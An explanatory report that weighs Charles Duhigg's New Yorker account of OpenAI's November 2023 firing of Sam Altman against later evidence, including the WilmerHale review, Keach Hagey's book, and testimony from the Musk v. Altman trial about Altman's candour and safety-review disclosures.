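# Charles Duhigg's Reporting on the OpenAI Board Crisis: Its Reception and How It Compares with Later Accounts

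## What Duhigg reported and how the article was received

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He got his job back five days later. At the start of December The New Yorker published Charles Duhigg's account of the episode, "The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI". Most of the article is about Microsoft, which had reportedly invested 13 billion dollars in OpenAI, and how the two companies built and released products together. A few paragraphs explain why the board fired Altman. Other writers who used the article drew mostly on these paragraphs, which were among the first to describe the directors' thinking in any detail.

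### The board and the five days

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Large AI systems turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power, and Altman and others decided that only a for-profit arm could raise the money for it. In late November 2023, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described the result as "a beast with two masters", because Microsoft owned shares in the for-profit arm but the nonprofit parent controlled it.

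Like any company's board, OpenAI's could fire its chief executive, but no one had authority over it. No shareholders could vote the directors out, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of AI that benefits humanity rather than to anyone's investment. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague from the board by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had invested billions but had no vote.

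OpenAI's board had six members that November. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and a co-founder, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and another co-founder. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to fire Altman. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and OpenAI had not replaced them, so four votes were enough.

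When the board announced Altman's firing, its only explanation was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". An internal memo that leaked the next day ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with finances, business, safety or security, and attributed the firing to a breakdown in communications. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) observed that many people assumed there had to be a bigger reason.

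After firing Altman, the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later gave the post to Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Brockman resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, also signed it and publicly apologised. By 22 November Altman was back, under a board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out.

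When Duhigg's article appeared, the directors had still not said what Altman had been less than candid about, and others were offering their own explanations. Reuters suggested that a research advance known as Q* had alarmed the board, though several sources soon played that down. Other reports, which CJR summarised, focused on Toner. They said that she wanted to go slowly and Altman wanted to go fast, that he objected to a paper she had co-written that was critical of OpenAI and favourable to its rival Anthropic, and that he tried to get her off the board. People online argued that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, or that the directors were simply incompetent.

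### How Duhigg made the article

Duhigg originally set out to write about how Microsoft and OpenAI worked together, and for about six months he had access to people at both companies. According to *An Open(AI) Marriage*, an item in the daily news newsletter NextDraft, he was finishing that story when the board fired Altman. He then spent about a week and a half rewriting it.

The article opens with Nadella taking a call from an OpenAI executive, who tells him that within twenty minutes the board will announce that it has fired Altman. Thanksgiving was six days away, and some people at Microsoft began to call the crisis "the Turkey-Shoot Clusterfuck". Much of the rest is a portrait of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and the join between the two parts is visible. Duhigg describes the memo to Nadella that came a week before Scott's appointment, Scott's hope that AI could help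 a friend who runs a nursing home deal with Medicare paperwork, and the Copilots, the assistants that Microsoft built into its software using OpenAI's models. At least some of the interviews with Scott took place before the crisis, and Duhigg mentions one of the last of these near the end of the article.

The magazine's subheading frames the article as a story about companies that had "honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely" until OpenAI's board blew up their plans. Duhigg had spent half a year with the partners and about ten days on the people who upset the partnership, and a reporter in that position tends to see the upset from the partners' side. This doesn't make his facts wrong, but he knew Microsoft's part of the story far better than the board's, so the article is probably most reliable on what Microsoft's executives saw and thought.

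Scott, Murati, Altman and Toner appear by name in Duhigg's article, and most of its material on the partnership, the products and the companies' approach to safety comes from named interviews. The account of the firing relies on people Duhigg does not name: someone familiar with the board's discussions, someone familiar with Altman's point of view, and people close to Microsoft. Readers cannot tell whether the person familiar with the board's discussions was a director, an adviser or an employee.

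Five of Duhigg's claims are specific enough, and important enough, to check against later evidence.

1. Altman misled directors about one another's views while he was trying to replace Toner. This comes from the person familiar with the board's discussions.
2. The quarrel was about trust. The directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, and this, rather than any single decision, was why they acted. It rests on the same side's account.
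3. Murati learned of the decision the evening before the board announced it.
4. Microsoft worked through three plans: back Murati and press the board to explain or reverse itself; use the money it had promised OpenAI but not yet handed over to get Altman reinstated; or hire Altman and his best colleagues. Like the claim about Murati, this belongs to an account of the weekend that comes largely from unnamed people close to the companies.
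5. Microsoft and OpenAI had a sound protocol for releasing AI safely. Here the named interviews count for most, Scott's and Murati's above all, and both of them had helped to run the thing they were describing.

Duhigg writes that when directors compared notes, some of them "felt" that Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal. His source goes further, saying that Altman played directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought" and that such things had gone on "for years". This stronger claim is one anonymous person's judgement of Altman's intentions. Duhigg also printed a reply from the person who knew Altman's view, who said that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in how he went about removing a director, but that he had not tried to manipulate anyone. Both sides agreed that Altman had wanted Toner gone, but they disagreed about whether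 he had been honest in trying to remove her.

A claim of this sort is "confirmed" if named people or documents support it, and "complicated" if it is true but leaves out something material. It is "contested" if one of the parties denies it and no evidence settles the matter, and "untested" if nothing that has come out since bears on it.

### News stories and recommendations

The passage about Toner was the most widely repeated. Ars Technica built a news story on it, as did the German AI news site The Decoder in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. CJR and others had already described the attempt to remove Toner, but Duhigg added how it was done. Altman reportedly spoke to directors one-to-one and told each that others already agreed. That detail gave the board's phrase "not consistently candid" a concrete meaning for the first time.

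The Decoder's version also lost some of Duhigg's careful sourcing by naming speakers for two remarks he had left anonymous. Duhigg ends his account of the board's reasoning with an unnamed speaker's remark that Altman is powerful and persuasive and is "now he's on notice that people are watching". The Decoder attributed the line to Toner. It also attributed "ham-fisted" to Altman himself, with an "allegedly", where Duhigg had it from someone describing Altman's view. Anyone who read only The Decoder would have thought that a director was already defending the firing on the record, when Toner's first long interview after the investigation was still almost six months away.

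Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, used the article as evidence that the board had meant what it said. In a post a few days after the article came out, he contrasted this explanation, which he called "a really dopey one", with the popular theories (D'Angelo's supposed conflict of interest, the bungling board, even a claim that Toner was a communist). He thought Duhigg's report fitted the simpler explanation exactly, and called it the first direct insight into the directors' thinking beyond their own statement.

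Marcus also pointed to the settlement terms. D'Angelo had kept his seat, Altman had given his up and let Brockman lose his, and Altman had agreed to an investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have accepted all this if the complaint were baseless, but a chief executive who had done nothing wrong might also have accepted it to get his company back. The Duhigg passage was much better evidence because it described conduct. Marcus trusted it partly because The New Yorker is famous for its fact-checking, which is a fair reason but a limited one. Checkers can confirm that a source said something and ask other people who were there about it, but that does not make an unnamed person's opinion of Altman's motives documentary evidence. In December 2023 the article made the board's stated reason much more plausible but did not prove it.

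Other outlets recommended the article. Gizmodo's two-sentence *The New Yorker has an rundown on the OpenAI drama* called it "basically a must-read" for anyone interested in what had happened at the company. Equity Mates, an investing publication, described it as one of the better long pieces on the "wild weekend" and said it follows Microsoft through those events. NextDraft recommended it for nearly the opposite reason to Gizmodo's, warning readers that it was "not about the hiring/firing stuff," though both outlets' descriptions are accurate given how Duhigg reported the article.

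### Criticism, and what lasted

Substantive criticism is scarce, and the closest example from specialists does not mention Duhigg. In March 2024 three law scholars, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, that coverage of Altman's ouster had focused "on the wrong actor". They said that OpenAI was not just another technology giant and that its story as a nonprofit had gone untold. They were criticising the press in general, but the criticism also fits Duhigg's article, which treats the board as what went wrong with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. If the directors' legal duty was to the mission, whether they upset Microsoft's plans is secondary, and the main question is whether they had good reason to think that Altman was keeping them from doing their job. Duhigg supplies evidence on that question but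 does not organise the article around it.

Some readers on an online forum were blunter, saying that the Toner passage was the part worth reading and that the rest was credulous about Microsoft and Scott. One objected that language models did badly at the tasks the article gave as examples of what a Copilot could do. Another did not believe an anecdote in which Scott's mother waits nearly seven hours in an emergency room and leaves without seeing a doctor, a delay that Scott says the right Copilot could have spared her. These anonymous posts refute nothing in the article, but they point to the same weakness as the law scholars did, that the article is least sceptical where Duhigg had the best access.

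Most other writers who used the article repeated the Toner passage, recommended the piece or borrowed its vocabulary, and very few tested its claims. Books, law reviews and court papers do not seem to have relied on it. The nickname "turkey-shoot clusterf*ck" was still in use in 2025, when it appeared in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, by Noor Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism. That story, a write-up of an excerpt from a forthcoming book on Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, mentions neither Duhigg nor the joke's origin at Microsoft.

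By then Hagey's account had largely replaced Duhigg's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), called hers "by far the most well-researched and complete piece on what happened". Mowshowitz had held since the weeks after the firing that Altman lied to directors about what other directors had said, to force one of them out. This is Duhigg's first claim in slightly harsher words. Mowshowitz thought that leaks in the following weeks had confirmed most of this, and that Hagey had now verified it. A reader new to the subject in 2025 would have found Duhigg's central claim in a fuller form, with more incidents and documents, and would have had little reason to go back to his earlier article.

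### The later accounts

Much of the newest evidence comes from a lawsuit that was not about Altman's firing. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and others in February 2024, accusing them of breaking the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in California in April 2026. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had run out. The jury therefore did not decide why the board fired Altman, but the case made public internal messages and sworn testimony from several of the people Duhigg wrote about.

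These are the main accounts against which to check Duhigg, in order of date.

- **December 2023:** The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a report with unnamed sources on the talks over Altman's return.
- **March 2024:** OpenAI's public summary of the WilmerHale review, which concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- **May 2024:** Toner's interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, which Fortune (2024) reported.
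- **March to May 2025:** Hagey's excerpt in the Wall Street Journal, then her book *The Optimist*, which draws on dozens of interviews with insiders.
- **May 2025:** *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.
- **October 2025:** Sutskever's deposition, testimony under oath before the trial, in Musk v. Altman.
- **2026:** court filings with Microsoft's internal emails and messages; GeekWire, a technology news site, went through more than 200 documents.
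- **April 2026:** a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised.
- **April to May 2026:** the Musk v. Altman trial, including Nadella's testimony on Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff, which The American Bazaar reported, and the verdict of 18 May on time limits.

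## The board's reasons: Altman's honesty and the attempt to remove Toner

The quarrel that Duhigg put at the centre of the firing began in October 2023, when Toner and her co-authors published "Decoding Intentions", a paper for policymakers on how an AI company can show that it means what it says on safety. They looked for "costly" signals, the kind a company would not send unless it was serious. Ars Technica's story on Duhigg's article, *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman “was not consistently candid”*, picked out the paper's contrast between OpenAI's public launch of ChatGPT and Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude. The Decoder quoted a passage saying that Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Toner, an OpenAI director, had compared the company unfavourably with a competitor while the Federal Trade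 Commission was investigating OpenAI over its training data.

Altman told Toner that her paper had harmed OpenAI. The complaint was plausible. Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman a few weeks later, said in his 2025 deposition that he had found the paper a strange thing for her to publish, and close to obviously inappropriate for a director.

Altman then spoke with directors individually about replacing Toner. Some of them compared notes afterward and felt he had misrepresented them. According to Duhigg, some directors already thought Altman "manipulative and conniving". Altman's defender conceded that his handling of the matter was "ham-fisted", but not that it was manipulative. The defender told Duhigg that the episode was a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and that some of the directors lacked experience and found their responsibilities intimidating.

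These two versions are closer than they look. Someone who lobbies colleagues one at a time and tells each that the others are coming round can easily overstate his support, and whether he is lying depends on what he knows at the time. Altman's support mattered because removing Toner took four of the six votes. He could presumably count on Brockman, and Sutskever testified that he himself had, at least at one point, supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. With Altman's own vote, that makes three, so the fourth would have had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo.

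### Why the early reports proved little

About a week after Duhigg's article appeared, the New York Times identified the director as McCauley. Its sources said Altman had called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a milder account the same month, saying that Altman had left "a misleading perception" in one discussion with one director that another thought Toner should leave.

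The detail most damaging to Altman came from a Bloomberg report, carried by The Star, that he offered during the talks about his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Such an offer would be close to an admission, but Bloomberg attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the situation, and to get back to OpenAI Altman might have offered an apology he did not think he owed.

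The reports also disagree about how many directors' views Altman misrepresented. Duhigg and Bloomberg say several, while the Times, the Journal and Hagey's later account say one. Perhaps several directors heard the claim but it was only about McCauley, and people changed the singular to a plural as they retold the story. Sutskever's testimony makes the plural harder to defend, because a claim that a director favoured Toner's removal is less likely to be a misrepresentation if that director had favoured it at some point.

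In May 2024 Toner made the accusation under her own name, telling The TED AI Show that after the paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Altman replied that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection but did not say which parts he disputed.

Soon afterwards, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, examined the interview claim by claim and compared the Times, Journal and New Yorker passages. The three publications seemed to agree, but all relied on unnamed people close to the events. As far as readers could tell, these might have been the same two people each time, possibly Toner and McCauley themselves. If so, the three articles had only two witnesses between them, both from the side that had lost. Toner had given the Journal an interview for its story, so she could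 have been both a named and an unnamed source in it. McCauley had not made the accusation publicly, even in an essay she and Toner wrote for The Economist, and nobody had released the notes that the directors compared.

The analyst judged the claim "equivocal" and thought the public evidence, if anything, leaned against an "egregious attempt to mislead the board". "Equivocal" was the right judgment for mid-2024. The analyst had weaker grounds for leaning towards Altman, mainly that Nadella and OpenAI's new directors still backed him. As the analyst admitted, Nadella had an enormous financial interest in OpenAI and might have kept Altman even if he knew Altman had lied.

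The interview also lowered the analyst's opinion of Toner as a witness, mainly because she had said that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman ran before OpenAI, fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied this and said that Altman only had to choose between the two jobs. Some commenters replied that losing a job after such an ultimatum amounts to being fired. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation later supported an account closer to Toner's. It reported that several Y Combinator founders and partners indicated that the parting was not entirely mutual, and that Graham had once told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". "Fired" may still be too strong, but Toner's use of the word no longer looks like a good reason to distrust the rest of what she said.

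### Names and sworn testimony

Hagey's 2025 account supplied the missing half of the conversation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz thought this alone justified the firing, because a chief executive who lies to directors about each other is trying to take control of the board that is supposed to control him.

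The story now names both directors and is much more specific than anything Duhigg had, but it is still partly second-hand. Sutskever testified that he did not speak to Hagey for the Wall Street Journal excerpt, so she must have got her version of what Altman told him from other people or from documents.

At the trial, the former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reported the recorded testimony of one director who had voted to fire him over the "toxic culture of lying" that this pattern encouraged. Sutskever runs a competing AI company, but his testimony is hard to dismiss as a rival's revenge because he also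 told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so damage to OpenAI would cost him money.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read Altman a list of people who had sworn that he lied to them, misled them or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) names them as Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he was not aware of their statements but did not agree with them. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His defence had hardly changed since December 2023. Both times, he and his allies disputed what he had intended more than what the directors had come to believe. He gave Farrow and Marantz a possible explanation when he said that he had been too much of a conflict avoider, especially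 early in his career, which might describe someone who tells each colleague something agreeable and hopes they don't compare what they heard.

The LessWrong verdict still broadly holds but needs revising. In mid-2024, two aggrieved directors could have produced the whole story between them. That is no longer possible, because Sutskever and Murati, who both worked with Altman every day, have also testified under oath that he was dishonest. But testimony about a pattern does not establish what Altman said about McCauley in one conversation. Only Altman and Sutskever know first-hand what they said to each other, and only McCauley can say whether she had given Altman any reason to think she wanted Toner out. Duhigg's cautious claim, that directors compared notes and felt misrepresented, is confirmed, although perhaps only one director felt misrepresented. His source's stronger claim, that Altman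 was deliberately lying, is contested, but the evidence for it is much better than it was.

### What the article left out

Duhigg's source said that things like this had been happening "for years", but the article's account of the board's complaint rests on one example, the Toner affair, which makes it look like the cause of the firing. Toner thought the press had "way overplayed" the paper. She said Altman tried to remove her in late October, when directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. Fortune, reporting the same interview, still wrote that the paper was where things "came to a head". Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

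This timing rules out the simplest theory hostile to the board, that it fired Altman because he tried to remove one of its members. Directors were secretly discussing how to remove him during the same weeks. The timing also helps Altman's case a little, because the directors who compared notes already distrusted him, and distrustful people are quicker to hear a lie where others might hear a clumsy exaggeration.

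Toner's other examples included inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and two matters that Duhigg's account of the board's reasons does not cover. One was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said that the board had no advance notice and learned about it on Twitter. Altman did not dispute this, but said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a broader release plan. Reporting in The Atlantic supports him on how little the company expected. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

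The LessWrong analyst thought the omission would be serious only if it broke a rule or expectation the board had set, and no one had produced one. Toner's trial testimony made the story less dramatic but, in a way, worse. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in their courtroom updates that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Forgetting to mention one minor product is forgivable, but if directors have stopped expecting to hear about launches, they are not overseeing very much.

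The other matter was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name but legally belonged to Altman. Toner said that he had not told the board he owned it, while constantly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the fund at $175 million and says that directors were surprised to learn that he owned it. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started and that he had no personal investment in it. By April he no longer owned it.

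None of this answers the complaint that he didn't tell the board. To know which of its members are independent, a board has to know who owns a fund with the company's name on it, even if the owner makes no money from it. The second half of Toner's charge is weaker. The LessWrong analyst searched for a public statement in which Altman claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI and found only narrower ones, such as his remark to a Senate hearing that he had "no equity". Molo attacked that remark at the trial because Altman had an indirect interest through another company. Altman may have said something broader to the directors in private, but Toner has not produced it. He testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself from transactions as appropriate, but he was answering questions about OpenAI's dealings with companies he invests in, not about the fund.

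### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. The new board put Taylor and Summers in charge of it, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

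The summary supports Duhigg's second claim, that the quarrel was about trust. The lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing, and they ruled out safety concerns as the reason. They also found that the board's announcement, with its phrase about candour, had accurately stated its decision and its reasons. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. In his deposition, Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, which is much what Altman's defender had told Duhigg.

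The two most quoted findings are that the board acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These are compatible, because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss. The second finding therefore leaves open whether firing him was a good decision. The directors' loss of trust in Altman does not show whether it was justified, either. The summary does not mention McCauley or the attempt to remove Toner, and it does not say whether Altman lied. Duhigg's second claim is confirmed as an account of why the directors acted, but the review did not publicly settle whether Altman deserved to be fired.

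In an essay answering Toner's criticisms, Altman's supporters Taylor and Summers cited the lawyers' review as evidence that safety concerns had not prompted the firing. Marcus objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that this refuted something the old board had never claimed. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour, and the lawyers had found its announcement accurate on that point.

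Toner and McCauley had complained in The Economist that OpenAI gave few specifics and did not let employees, the press or the public see the report. Two years later Farrow and Marantz found that no written report existed. People involved told them that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally to Taylor and Summers, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor confirmed the substance of this, saying that the briefings had left "no need for a formal written report". Farrow said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the only thing published was a press release of about 800 words, whereas the same firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had filled hundreds of published pages.

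Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. One employee said the investigators cared about the few days of boardroom drama and not about Altman's history of integrity. Another person close to the inquiry said the lawyers had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity". Some of the lawyers involved defended the inquiry as independent, careful and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough. Without a written record, an outsider cannot tell which view is right. The 30,000 documents are better evidence of the lawyers' effort than of their conclusions about Altman's honesty.

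The lack of a written report also weakens the LessWrong analysis's case for Altman, which rested partly on the assumption that at least five directors had read WilmerHale's report and kept him on anyway. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

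Duhigg's source on the board's side had expected a full investigation and new directors who could stand up to Altman. There was an investigation, and when it ended OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. But the source was too hopeful about who would run the investigation. During the crisis Altman had texted Nadella to suggest a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". That is very nearly what happened. McCauley later testified that when Taylor had come up for a board seat before, she had worried that he would defer to Altman. In March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that the investigation was complete, Taylor's board gave Altman back his seat.

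## Whether safety was part of the dispute

Duhigg gave two accounts of what safety had to do with the firing, and they don't quite agree. In a short newsletter interview that The New Yorker sent to readers with the article, he rejected the popular story that people at OpenAI thought Altman was moving too fast and taking too many risks, calling it "not really right at all". He said the directors disliked Altman, felt that he was manipulating them, and struck back. "There was no debate over an issue such as safety," he said.

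The article is more careful than the newsletter, which gives the impression that the dispute was only a clash of personalities. According to the article, the directors believed that OpenAI's mission required them to watch for AI becoming too dangerous, and that they couldn't do this with Altman in charge. Someone aware of their thinking told Duhigg that nobody can make sure AI benefits humanity "if they can't hold the C.E.O. accountable". On this account, Altman's honesty mattered largely because of safety.

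People who argue over whether the firing was "about safety" often mean different things. The directors might have wanted to slow OpenAI's releases, they might have caught Altman making false statements about safety reviews, or they might have thought that no board could keep AI safe if its chief executive misled it. The evidence is against the first explanation and fairly strong for the other two.

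### The pace of releases

In the leaked memo, which Duhigg quotes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, ruled out safety as a reason for the board's decision. According to The Washington Post, which obtained the memo, Lightcap also wrote that senior executives were "completely surprised" and had been talking to the board to try to understand the decision. The memo is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lightcap was describing the board's reasons a day after he learned of its decision, and he had a frightened workforce to calm.

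The WilmerHale lawyers, who had months and far more documents, also ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as reasons for the firing. The former directors don't dispute this. If they had acted to stop a dangerous product, they had good reason to say so, because it would have been a much better defence than a vague phrase about candour and closer to the mission they were supposed to protect.

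Even the board's complaint about the launch of ChatGPT was mainly that it hadn't been told. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but saying that the directors thought ChatGPT was dangerous would have helped Musk more.

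Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk, reached the same view as Duhigg. After reading Sutskever's deposition in 2025, he wrote that the attempt to fire Altman was mostly not a fight over AI safety and was about "ordinary business issues". People who share Mowshowitz's worry had some interest in saying this, because Altman's allies had blamed them for the firing. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who advised Altman that weekend, has insisted that it was a coup by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good it can and came to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, told Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". The theory that safety drove the firing was useful to Altman's side, because it made the directors look like fanatics and drew attention away from what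 they said he had done.

Some directors did have views about speed. Toner's paper had praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, and Sutskever feared what OpenAI was building. But nobody has produced a message, memo or testimony in which the directors say they were removing Altman to delay a product. Duhigg's blunter statement is right on this narrow point.

### False statements about safety reviews

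OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, also called the Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to approve new models and features before release. It had no power over Altman's job. OpenAI's directors did not sit on it to check each product, but relied on Altman and his staff to tell them what it had approved. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, which made it almost impossible to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on her interview. Later reporting and testimony have added details about three episodes.

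The earliest incident involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The winter before, Altman told the directors at a meeting that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the summary of Hagey's account. Farrow and Marantz, who drew on internal messages, date the meeting to December 2022 and add that Toner found out by asking for the paperwork. One of the unapproved features let users adapt the model to particular tasks, and the other made it a personal assistant.

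Altman may have confused features under review with features that had passed. Farrow and Marantz print no denial from him alongside this charge, though they print his replies to many others. Both accounts show that the directors got a wrong answer to a direct question about safety, and would have gone on believing it if Toner had not asked for documents. Neither account shows that OpenAI then released the two features without approval.

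As McCauley left that meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the joint safety board's approval. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

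In June 2024 Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the story, telling the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the Times published his denial, he said that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had in fact run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the joint safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. India is the best established of the three episodes because Microsoft has admitted skipping the review. The case against Altman is less complete. Microsoft ran the test, and his fault was not telling OpenAI's board about it, which is serious only if he knew about the test when he briefed them.

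Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, testified at the 2026 trial that the model in India was not especially dangerous, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), which reported her testimony, describes the episode as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

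The third episode came in 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go through the joint safety board. Her deposition, which the court played in May 2026, is the strongest evidence that this was false. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that he and Altman "were not saying the same thing" in substance. To be safe, she sent the model through the review anyway.

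Kwon replied to her on Slack, the company's chat system, that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Farrow and Marantz found the exchange in the memos that Sutskever had compiled for his fellow directors. An OpenAI representative told them that the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes its importance but not the facts. The message from the time and the sworn testimony are both evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but neither shows that he knew it was. Kwon's confusion would make sense if Altman had lied, but also if Altman was busy, half-heard a lawyer and took the answer he wanted.

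Some courtroom versions of this episode make Altman look worse than the evidence supports. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo was asking an expert on nonprofit law to assume certain facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts this one. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that Altman wrongly claimed the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. That seems to combine two events, because the other accounts describe an early GPT-4 in India in 2022 and mention no legal advice there.

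False or missing information about safety reviews was among the directors' grounds for firing Altman, and they did not invent the complaint afterwards. Sutskever sent his memos, which included the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in the autumn of 2023, before the firing. Toner and McCauley already knew about the earlier episodes, and McCauley had written to her colleagues that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny". It is harder to judge how heavily safety counted, because the memos also accused Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other, which could happen at any company.

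### Honesty as a condition of safety

Murati's testimony supports both of Duhigg's statements. She gave the court its clearest example of a false statement about a safety review, but also testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, which made her job harder. This is a management problem for an executive trying to ship products, but it also keeps a director, whose only job is to make sure the company acts for humanity's benefit, from knowing whether anyone is being careful.

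Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety before the vote. He told another director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button", and wrote in the memos that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

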